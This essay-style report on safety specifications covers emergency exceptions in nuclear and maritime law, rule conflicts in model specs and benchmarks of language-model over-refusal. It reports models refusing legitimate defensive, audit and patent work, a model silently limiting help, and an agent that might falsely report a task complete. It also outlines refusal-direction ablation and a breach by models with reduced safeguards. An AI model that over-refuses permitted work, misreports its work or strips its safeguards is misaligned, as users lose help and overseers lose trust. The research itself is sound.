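Whether waiting is safer depends on the situation. After a collision with a pedestrian, moving can be catastrophic, and such collisions are rare enough that remote staff could deal with each one immediately. In a blackout, crossing intersections slowly in turn is a familiar manoeuvre, and a great many cars need confirmation at once. A general policy of requiring more confirmation, or less, would have made one of these cases worse.

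The Cruise car also contributed to the danger earlier by speeding up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane after the first impact. Koopman's account therefore supports stricter rules in some cases and better recognition of the situation in others, but not removing rules in general.

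### Exceptions and loopholes

An obvious objection to emergency exceptions is that every one is a loophole. A company could call a costly shutdown an emergency, or a captain could ignore the rules to save time and claim afterwards that there was danger. Exceptions also tend to multiply. Section 50.54 now has a separate paragraph, (dd), that lets plants depart from their licences in a national security emergency, for purposes other than protecting the public from the reactor.

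At sea, an exception to the rules can create danger even if everyone acts in good faith. When one ship must hold its course and the other must keep clear, each relies on the other to do so. If both improvise, they may turn into each other. Bozzi reports that courts therefore insist on the rules wherever the rules still offer protection.

Bozzi discusses a collision between two ships, the *FMG Sydney* and the *MSC Apollo*, off Tianjin in August 2020. The *Apollo* had a duty to keep clear. Its side argued that the ships would not have collided if the *Sydney* had agreed by radio to pass on the other side and turned to make room. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would have placed an agreement between two ships above the rules that every ship relies on.

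Courts have kept the exception narrow. The danger must be immediate and clear, the departure must be reasonably likely to avoid it, and the ship must depart no further than necessary. A ship that departs from the rules must prove that it was justified. Bozzi writes mainly about Rule 17 and its predecessors, but the same problem arises under Rule 2(b).

Judges also recognise that a test can be too strict. They do not expect perfect nerve from a captain whom another ship has put in danger, or blame one who took due care but, as later evidence shows, acted slightly too early or too late. Without this allowance, captains might avoid using the exception even when they needed it, just as reactor crews were reluctant to break the terms of their licences before 1983.

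The nuclear and maritime rules rely on similar protections: a narrow trigger, a responsible person who decides, and a review afterwards. The beam room example shows that it matters where the designer puts each one. Guarantee G4 requires the beam to run in the step after a start request, which conflicts with G1 and G2 if the alarm sounds in that step.

The designer can add an exception to G4 in several ways. In the table, a is an approval signal that a supervisor may or may not send, and m is an "emergency mode" signal that the controller itself sets.

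| What G4 requires in the next step | Can any controller comply with G1 to G4? | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| b (no exception) | no | An alarm in that step defeats every controller |
| b ∨ f (beam on, or alarm sounding) | yes | The duty lapses only while the alarm sounds |
| b ∨ (f ∧ a) (beam on, or alarm and approval) | no | An alarm without approval defeats every controller |
| b ∨ m (beam on, or emergency mode) | yes | The controller can declare an emergency whenever a dose is due |

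The earlier repair of G4 adds an exception for an alarm. This makes the specification realizable again and keeps all the protection from radiation and fire, but part of a dose is lost when the exception applies.

Requiring approval as well makes the specification unrealizable again, because the environment can request a start, sound the alarm and then withhold approval. Waymo's cars likewise had to wait for an answer that could arrive too late. The NRC avoided a version of this problem when it decided that a crew would not need the regulator's agreement. Section 50.54(y) still requires approval before the action, but from the company's own staff, which shortens the wait without removing it.

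A report afterwards does not have this drawback. Suppose the designer adds a signal r for an entry in a log and requires

G(skipped → X r)

where "skipped" means that a dose was due and the beam stayed off. The controller sets r, so it can always comply, and the duty begins one step after the alarm. The rule makes every use of the exception visible without restricting what the controller can do during the fire.

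The emergency mode in the last row of the table is a true loophole, because a controller could declare an emergency at every step and never have to finish a dose. The designer can close it by adding the rule G(m → f), which allows the controller to declare an emergency only when the alarm sounds. The emergency mode then allows the same unfinished doses as the exception for an alarm.

Reactor crews and captains, like a controller that sets m, decide for themselves whether there is an emergency. A regulator cannot add the equivalent of G(m → f), because no single signal marks every emergency, including unforeseen ones. A list of specific triggers would be easier to verify, but a list written before 1979 would probably have omitted the nitrogen at Three Mile Island. Regulators and courts therefore leave the trigger partly to judgment and rely on people to review that judgment afterwards.

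## Language models that refuse too much

Developers of large language models also write rules for their systems. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Like a reactor's technical specifications, such rules can forbid help that someone urgently needs. Premise 4 then fails, because the rules leave out the harm of not acting. Premise 5 fails if people who are refused turn to something less safe.

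A language model's rules resemble a formal specification in several ways. The user's message is the input and the model's response is the output. Many rules have an "if" part, such as a request for dangerous instructions, and a "then" part that limits the response. Adding a prohibition tightens the rules because it is meant to leave fewer acceptable responses. The Model Spec also ranks its sections by authority, much as a rulebook ranks the rules for a self-driving car, so the higher-ranked rule takes precedence when two conflict.

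The comparison with formal specifications fails in two ways. A language model's rules are written in ordinary language, and words such as "harm" and "typically" leave room for disagreement about whether a response complies. Training also enforces the rules only approximately. The argument for stricter rules is valid only for systems that meet them, and no developer can prove that a large language model does. A stricter rule may therefore fail to prevent some dangerous answers while causing unintended refusals.

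*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow their own developers' rules. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each rule, and a model from each company judged that company's responses. Anthropic's responses complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to draw out failures as well as successes, so these rates do not describe everyday use. All three companies have since released newer models.

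One case from Ahmed and colleagues shows that a model can give a better response by breaking a rule. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the assistant to try to prevent the harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic safety tips instead. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the responses as violations. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the violations to both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it. Read this way, the rule forbids a corrective action, and a model that followed it perfectly would be less useful to someone whose companion had stopped breathing.

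### Conflicting rules in the Model Spec

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the text of the Model Spec for conflicts, using a method they call VeriSpec. Suppose two rules have the same authority. Their conditions are P₁ and P₂, and the responses they require are Q₁ and Q₂. The rules conflict if

∃s: P₁(s) and P₂(s) hold, and no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s)

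where s is a situation that could really occur. In the language of games, the user is the environment, and s is a countertrace only one step long. The model may be able to comply in every other situation, so the rules can be satisfiable without being realizable.

The researchers applied this definition to the version of 18 August 2026:

1. An AI coding agent marked the statements that prescribe behaviour and split each into a condition and a required response, together with any examples or exceptions needed to interpret it. This produced 405 rules.
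2. The researchers' software grouped the rules by topic and authority, giving 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons.
3. Claude Opus 5 searched each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that the context did not settle the matter.
4. Two people judged each candidate independently and discussed any on which they disagreed.

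The search produced 13 candidates, and the reviewers confirmed five.

| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back | Change nothing the user did not ask to change | Code meant for use should run |
| A local law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it | Obey applicable law | Tell the user about legally required omissions |
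| A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery | State clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong | Do not impose a viewpoint on creative work |
| A program will process the translation of a false sentence | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
| A parent whose conduct endangers a child asks for reassurance | The model may be polite to avoid worsening self-image concerns | Do not flatter the user |

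The last case does not quite fit the researchers' definition. Its first rule permits politeness but does not require it, so a model that declines to flatter the parent breaks neither rule. The definition also covers only pairs of rules, so VeriSpec would miss a conflict like the one in the beam room, where G1, G2 and G4 conflict although any two of them are compatible. The five cases therefore do not reliably show how many conflicts the document contained.

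Most apparent conflicts turned out not to be real on closer reading. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16 conflicts, and the reviewers rejected all of them. When they used the same 32 groups but did not require evidence, the model reported 221 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed three.

A synthesis tool produces nothing when its rules conflict, which alerts the engineer to the problem. But a language model trained on conflicting rules still answers, and its training determines which rule it breaks.

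Over-refusal also hindered the audit. Proprietary models often refused to analyse the document in depth because it named OpenAI and its models, so the researchers replaced those names with invented ones. They tried Claude Fable 5.1 as the verifier, but it blocked most requests under Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity content.

### From detailed guidance to five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company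 retired much of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and an updated ranking of instructions.

The CPR case shows why this approach is appealing. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, which is also why the NRC let reactor crews judge what counts as an "emergency". A model that understands why a rule exists could recognise when following it would defeat its purpose.

Judgment is harder to check than a rule, however. Ahmed and colleagues found it easy to evaluate OpenAI's former rule that a refusal should typically be a single sentence, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a response minimised harm. Values can also conflict, for example when a user makes a risky but informed choice. A method like VeriSpec cannot readily find such conflicts, because values do not prescribe fixed responses for the software to compare. A model with more discretion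 may also be easier to talk into a harmful answer.

So far, the change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new text (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). The same article likens the approach to Anthropic's, which guides models with written principles and makes the values behind them more transparent.

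### How researchers measure over-refusal

A language model over-refuses when it refuses a legitimate request. Two test sets from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, made over-refusal a standard measurement. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

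Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran these and two other test sets on 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They measured two rates:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest |
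|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was practically zero (−0.03). Airavata refused the most harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, while the larger Qwen model did well on both measures. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

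The figures depend heavily on the test. Airavata's over-refusal rate was 40.7% on one set of prompts and 1.6% on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas used language models as judges. The over-refusal rates from two judges made by different developers had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. The audit left out proprietary models, and many of the models it covered are several generations old, so its rates do not describe the leading systems of late 2026.

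Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested what happens when a developer makes one model stricter, which a correlation across different models cannot show. They added 11 defences to six open-weight models. The strictest, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering it. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the share of unsafe prompts that the model accepted from 11% to 0%, but the model then fully refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas had measured an over-refusal rate of 4.9% for the same model without the defence, though with a different judge.

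Other defences did not improve safety. Retokenization, which alters the prompt to disrupt attacks, often led models to refuse safe prompts. On one DeepSeek model, it also raised the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 18% to 33%. After adding a safeguard, developers have to measure both how often the model refuses safe prompts and how often it accepts unsafe ones, because either can get worse.

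### Refusals that inconvenience and refusals that endanger

Many over-refusals waste time or give offence but endanger nobody. Someone whose question about stopping a Python process is refused can look up the command. A newsletter from the law firm Steptoe reports that Claude Fable 5 balked at ordinary patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

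A refusal reduces safety when someone is harmed, or is more likely to be harmed, because help comes late or not at all. Whether this happens depends on how urgent the situation is and whether the person can get help elsewhere. Benchmarks such as XSTest count every refusal equally, so a model with a low refusal rate could still refuse in the situations where people most need an answer.

Such refusals are likely in cybersecurity, because defenders have to discuss the same tools and techniques as attackers. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused requests from the competition. They analysed 2,390 requests, all of which served a legitimate defensive purpose.

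| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| No security terms | 11.2% |
| Security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| No statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Both security terms and a statement of authorization | 50.0% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
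| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with security terms 2.72 times as often as requests without them, but a simple word filter does not explain the pattern. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from security terms and statements of authorization alone, they scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical representation of the whole request raised the score to 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to how closely a request resembled harmful ones in meaning, which puts much of a defender's ordinary work at risk of refusal.

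Models refused more often when a request included a statement of authorization. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from refused requests but kept the technical content, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may have come from asking again, since a model can answer differently on a second attempt. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as a trick because attackers often make them too.

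The true refusal rates are probably lower than the table suggests. A program classified the responses by looking for certain phrases and counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. In a sample of 200 responses, it counted 50% as refusals, while human raters counted 35%. The comparison of requests with and without security terms is observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

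The study measured refusals, not break-ins, so it does not show that any team lost a system because a model refused to help. But system hardening and incident response are corrective actions, and a student who has to rephrase a question during an attack loses time. An AI agent defending a network without supervision might not rephrase at all, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail silently and report the task as complete.

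### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a breach of its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading commercial models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's account, the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

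The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline and identify stolen credentials in hours rather than the usual days. Running it themselves also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Campbell and colleagues had found no refusals for log analysis. The difference may lie in what the logs contained, since thousands of lines of working attack code look more harmful than a question about how to search a log.

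Premise 4 failed here because the safeguards accounted for the risk of helping an attacker but not the harm of turning away a defender. That harm may have been small, since Hugging Face reported no delay or damage from the refusals. But Hugging Face could run a large model itself, and many victims of an attack would lack the skill and hardware to do so.

The incident bears on Premise 5 in a more complicated way. The responders did move to a model outside the providers' safeguards, but the move was safe for them and even protected their data. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. The danger is that if many organisations follow that advice, more people will have access to models that no provider monitors, and the safeguards on commercial models will cover less of what people do with AI.

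Both sides of the policy debate have used the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that relying on proprietary models during an attack is dangerous, though his business is built on open ones. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, stating that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

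### Responses to people with suicidal thoughts

If a chatbot refuses to engage with someone who says they are thinking of suicide, it can leave them without a response at a dangerous moment. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded to more than 3,000 public posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A separate model judged whether each response engaged with the person and checked it for 29 warning signs, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

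Refusals came mostly from a few small models. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never refused, but many of their responses had at least one warning sign.

The researchers then gave the models more information. In one condition, they added labels describing the themes in a post, such as loneliness. In another, they added instructions that clinicians had helped to write, which told the model to acknowledge what the person had said, check whether they were safe, and help them reach other people. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on posts from Reddit show the difference:

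| What the model received | Refused to engage | Response had a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 12.9% | 55.5% |
| The post and labels | 1.2% | 71.8% |

The model engaged more often but responded worse when it was given labels. When models received the clinicians' instructions without labels, the share of responses with a warning sign fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the models that had refused most often refused less. When the models received both labels and instructions, at most 3.3% of responses to the Reddit posts had a warning sign.

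Goel and colleagues also suppressed refusals inside two of the models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction d, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusal. They then removed that direction from each internal list h:

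h′ = h − (h · d)d

In Phi-4-mini, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12%. It also made the model engage with more of the posts about suicide, although the researchers had used no such posts to find the direction. But the share of responses with a warning sign rose from 45% to 71% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include every one the model had refused.

Removing a restriction was therefore not enough to make the models safer. The clinicians' instructions worked by adding duties, and in that sense they made the specification stricter. G2 likewise makes the beam room safer by adding a duty to unlock the door in a fire.

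The study has important limits. The posts came from social media rather than chatbot conversations, most of the models were small, and a language model scored the responses. Goel and colleagues point out that their measures do not show whether a response would help a real person. They do not propose abolishing refusals, since a model may need to refuse to give instructions for self-harm while still responding to the person's distress.

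### Why a provider might still refuse

The strongest reason for strict safeguards is that a provider cannot see who is asking. If a defender and an attacker send the same text, and the text alone determines the model's response, the provider can only help both or refuse both, however well the model interprets the text. Campbell and colleagues recommend that models reason about intent, but this can help only when the conversation contains some evidence of that intent.

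A claim of authorization is weak evidence because anyone can type it, and it can even count against the person who makes it. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers each send one request, so 5% of requests come from attackers. If 10% of the defenders and 60% of the attackers claim to be authorized, the claim comes from 95 defenders and 30 attackers, so 24% of the people making it are attackers. A model would be right to treat the claim as evidence of an attacker, but most of the people it refused on that basis would be defenders.

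Weak safeguards can also lead to serious damage. After Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test. The company had deliberately reduced the models' refusals of cybersecurity requests for the test. The incident shows what such models can do without ordinary safeguards, though it does not prove that those safeguards would have prevented the breach.

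Refusals still have some use even though open-weight models exist. According to Forlini, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had a reputation for matching Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already released newer models. An attacker limited to open models may therefore have to use a weaker one.

Governments have also pushed providers towards caution. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The Steptoe newsletter found Fable more prone to refuse when it returned. A provider in this position has much more reason to fear a harmful answer, which can take its product off the market, than a refusal, which burdens the user.

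### Verified access

If text alone cannot separate defenders from attackers, a provider can ask for a credential c and check it. The response then becomes R(x, c), so two people who send the same text can receive different answers. Unlike a typed claim, a good credential is hard for an attacker to copy.

OpenAI runs such a scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, and encourages defenders to apply. Hugging Face joined it only after the breach. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, complains that no frontier provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Her claim seems too strong given OpenAI's programme, but an organisation that discovers an attack at night and has never applied still has no such route.

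Approval that a defender has to seek during an emergency may come too late, as with the approval signal in the beam room. Providers could reduce the problem by enrolling hospitals, utilities and security teams in advance, but they would probably miss small organisations that do not expect an attack.

A credential also identifies a person or an organisation without showing what they intend to do. An employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it, so providers would still need to monitor what verified users do. In some emergencies, such as when a user describes suicidal thoughts, a chatbot should respond without first asking for proof of identity.

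### Partial answers

A model can also withhold only the dangerous part of an answer and help with the rest, which researchers call safe completion. The model does not need to know who is asking. A model that receives a log full of attack commands could list the stolen credentials and the affected machines without improving the attacker's code. A model talking to someone with suicidal thoughts could decline to discuss methods and still respond to their distress.

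Safe completion works only if the request reaches the model, because a separate filter that blocks the whole message also prevents a partial answer. It also works less well when the defender needs the dangerous details. Somebody repairing a flaw may have to know exactly how an attack exploits it, and general advice to install updates would not tell them. Campbell and colleagues counted generic guidance without usable details as a refusal, so the same response could count as a safe completion in one study and an over-refusal in another.

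A partial answer can be more dangerous than a refusal if the user does not know that it is partial. Anthropic initially designed Fable 5 to silently limit its help with some requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Willison recounts, and changed the design so that flagged requests visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8. Those requests had nothing to do with emergencies, but silent limits would be hazardous in one, because responders may trust an incomplete analysis and leave an attacker inside their systems. If they can see that a weaker model has taken over, they know to check its work or look for help elsewhere.

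## Judging whether a tightening lowers safety

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should apply more caution to instructions that unlock behaviour than to instructions to be more conservative. Suppose a business lets Claude swear, and a user's message includes text, supposedly from the business, that forbids swearing. Claude can follow it, because it would stop swearing even if the user asked. Claude should be wary of text that supposedly permitted something new.

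Engineers and regulators could apply the same policy to specifications, approving a tightening after a light review but requiring a full argument for any loosening. Three reasons support this policy, but each has exceptions.

### The case for asking less of a tightening

Loosening a guarantee allows behaviours that the old specification excluded, some of which may be dangerous. Tightening allows no new behaviours, but it can remove a corrective action, as the ban on isolating the tanks at Three Mile Island did, or leave a controller with only its fallback. It can also disqualify a working controller, which someone then has to alter. After a loosening, the old controller still complies and doesn't have to be changed.

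It may not be obvious whether a proposed change is a tightening or a loosening. An added assumption, such as A1 in the beam room, looks like a tightening but works as a loosening. A reviewer who wanted to give tightenings an easier review would first have to confirm that the new specification implies the old one, which it does not with A1.

Another reason is that people usually press for looser rules. Relaxed rules save companies money and give users the answers they want, and Anthropic warns that people may impersonate the company to manipulate Claude. If most bad proposals would loosen the rules, reviewers with limited time should concentrate on those.

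There can also be pressure to tighten a rule, for instance after a publicised accident or when a government threatens to take a product off the market. Attackers could benefit from a stricter filter too. An intruder who knew how commercial models had responded to Hugging Face's log could leave attack commands behind so that the defender's model refuses to help. Who gains from a change is therefore a better guide to how closely to examine it than whether it tightens or loosens a rule.

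The last reason is that people can lift a needless restriction later, but cannot undo a death or a leak. But a restriction can also cause a death, and nobody will lift it unless they notice the harm. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, there is a transcript that a journalist or a court can read. Someone who gets no answer usually leaves, and the provider does not see any harm that follows.

Restrictions are not always removed when they stop being useful. Waymo kept its confirmation checks until a blackout exposed their drawbacks, and the NRC took four years after Three Mile Island to let crews depart from their licences in an emergency. Two cases cannot show how often this happens. Removing a restriction can also be unsafe, because people may then rely on a protection, such as the beam room's interlock, that verification never tested while the restriction was in force.

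These objections do not rule out a narrower policy, under which an urgent tightening can take effect before its full review if doing less is nearly harmless in that situation and the rule expires unless someone renews it. Because the rule expires, anyone who wants to keep it has to justify it, even if nobody has recorded its drawbacks.

Anthropic describes stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and wants its AI model, Claude, to comply when a request to pause really comes from Anthropic. But the company recognizes that some restrictions can do harm. Even if a business instructs otherwise, Claude should by default refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

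### A break-even calculation

A stricter rule may cause more harm than it prevents. This example compares the two using invented numbers. A chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A loose filter stops 80% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. A strict filter stops 95% and wrongly blocks 20%. Each malicious request that succeeds causes 10 units of harm, and each wrongly blocked request causes c units.

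| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests that succeed, of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 9,900 | 198 | 1,980 |
| Total cost | 200 + 198c | 50 + 1,980c |

The strict filter prevents 15 malicious successes, which saves 150 units, and blocks 1,782 more legitimate requests. It is better only if

c < 150 / 1,782 ≈ 0.084

The strict filter does less total harm only if one malicious success does more harm than about 119 wrongful refusals. If c is 0.05, the strict filter does 149 units of harm and the loose one about 210. If c is 0.1, the strict filter does 248 and the loose one about 220.

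Some of the attackers that the strict filter stops may get what they want from another model. If half of the extra 15 do, the filter prevents only 7.5 successes, and the limit on c falls by half, to about 0.042. If all of them do, the strict filter prevents nothing extra and is worse at any positive c. In general, the limit is

H × M × (1 − d) / B

where H is the harm of one malicious success, M is the number of extra malicious requests stopped, d is the share of those that succeed elsewhere, and B is the number of extra legitimate requests blocked.

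The limit also depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were malicious, the same two filters would break even at about 0.008, a tenth of the original figure.

Because c is an average, a few emergencies can determine which filter is better. If every wrongful refusal did only 0.01 units of harm, the strict filter would be better. If one in 100 instead did as much harm as a malicious success, c would rise to about 0.11 and the loose filter would be better.

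To use this calculation for a real filter, a provider would have to measure:

- the share of requests that are malicious, which means judging intent from a sample
- how many malicious requests each filter stops once attackers have adapted to it
- how many legitimate requests each filter blocks in everyday use, since rates vary widely between benchmarks
- the harm that a malicious success causes
- what happens to people after a wrongful refusal, especially in emergencies
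- where stopped attackers go, and whether refused users turn to something less safe, which would add to c

The consequences of refusals are probably the hardest to measure, and neither Campbell and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tracked them. The calculation is useful even without a value for c, because instead of relying on a general preference for caution, a provider can ask whether a typical wrongful refusal does less than 1/119 of the harm of a successful attack.

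### Checks for a proposed tightening

A reviewer who has confirmed that the new specification implies the old one can put it through seven checks:

- **Satisfiable:** at least one sequence of events meets the new specification.
- **Realizable:** some system can meet it whatever the environment does.
- **Well-separated:** the system cannot force the environment to break the assumptions.
- **Not vacuous:** every part of every guarantee, old or new, makes a difference to the verification result.
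- **Feasible in reachable states:** the system never arrives in a state where the constraints permit no action.
- **Corrective actions still permitted:** the system can reduce harm under way without waiting for approval that may come too late.
- **Fallback examined:** someone has established what the system does if it runs out of permitted actions anyway, and how dangerous that is.

Software can do much of this checking when the specification is formal and small enough. People have to supply the list of corrective actions, because a tool cannot identify which missing behaviour would have prevented harm. They also have to interpret the results. For example, a vacuity warning about a backup rule is not a reason to delete the rule.

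The first two checks show why a tightening may need more formal scrutiny than a loosening. Weakening a guarantee cannot make a realizable specification unrealizable, so if the old specification passed both checks, the loosened one will too. Adding even one guarantee can make a specification fail either check. A loosening needs its own review of the harm that newly accepted behaviours could do, but that review does not replace these checks when somebody adds a rule.

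None of the seven checks detects people moving to a less safe alternative, because the specification doesn't cover those people. A tightening that passes all seven checks still needs something like the break-even calculation.

### Over-wide world models in guaranteed-safe AI

The proofs in guaranteed-safe AI hold relative to a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want this model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to be conservative. A conservative model includes everything the real world could do, and usually some things it could not. A system that is safe in every case a conservative model includes is also safe in the real world.

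Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model could instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to establish safety for every behaviour in the set.

Widening a world model is therefore a form of tightening, and the opposite of adding A1, which took one kind of fire out of consideration. If W is the set of worlds that the model allows, the actions that a verifier can prove safe are

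safe(W) = ⋂ safe(w), taken over every world w in W

where safe(w) is the set of actions that are safe in world w, and ⋂ means that an action must belong to all of these sets. Adding a world can remove actions from the result, but can never add any.

Suppose the specification for the beam room is that nobody gets hurt. If the model allows only fires inside the room, unlocking the door during an alarm is provably safe. A wider model might also allow a fire in the corridor, where people leaving the room would walk into the flames. Either locking or unlocking the door could then hurt someone, depending on where the fire is, so the verifier can approve neither. If the model also allows a lock that registers as shut when it is open, the verifier can never approve running the beam. Each addition is reasonable, but together they leave no useful action that anyone can prove safe. When the alarm sounds,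 the fallback will determine whether the door is locked.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The highest-ranked kind requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That may be achievable for narrow claims about a component, and they suggest combining rigorous models of sensors with weaker models of social settings. But for an action with physical consequences, a model that includes every possible world is the extreme case of an over-wide model, because almost any useful action does harm in some conceivable world.

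In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested a guardrail with this problem. They compare its task to that of a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. To be sure of not underestimating a risk, the committee must adopt the highest estimate from any member. Similarly, the guardrail rejects an action if any theory that is sufficiently plausible given the evidence puts the probability of harm above a limit.

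In the experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. When the guardrail considered few theories, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. When it considered many, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. An agent that did nothing only missed out on reward, so the experiment could not show the harm that inaction does in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, because some theories that fit all the data may still classify harmless actions as harmful.

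In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a theoretical cautious agent that can defer to a mentor, such as a human. The agent considers its most probable world models, up to a chosen share of its total belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. If even that worst case has no value, the agent lets the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event.

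The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent with this guarantee would probably not have isolated the tanks at Three Mile Island if no one had done so before, and the crew would have depended on the mentor to act in time. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Narrowing the model with evidence

A designer can make more actions provably safe in the model by deleting possible worlds from it, but this is dangerous if the real world is among them. It is safer to gather evidence that rules worlds out. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulated this for AI agents that act on old records. For example, an agent has a note saying that a folder contains only temporary files. In one possible world the note is still correct, and in another somebody has since put shared results there. Deleting the folder is safe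 only in the first world, so the agent may not do it. But it can check who owns the folder, which may rule out the second world.

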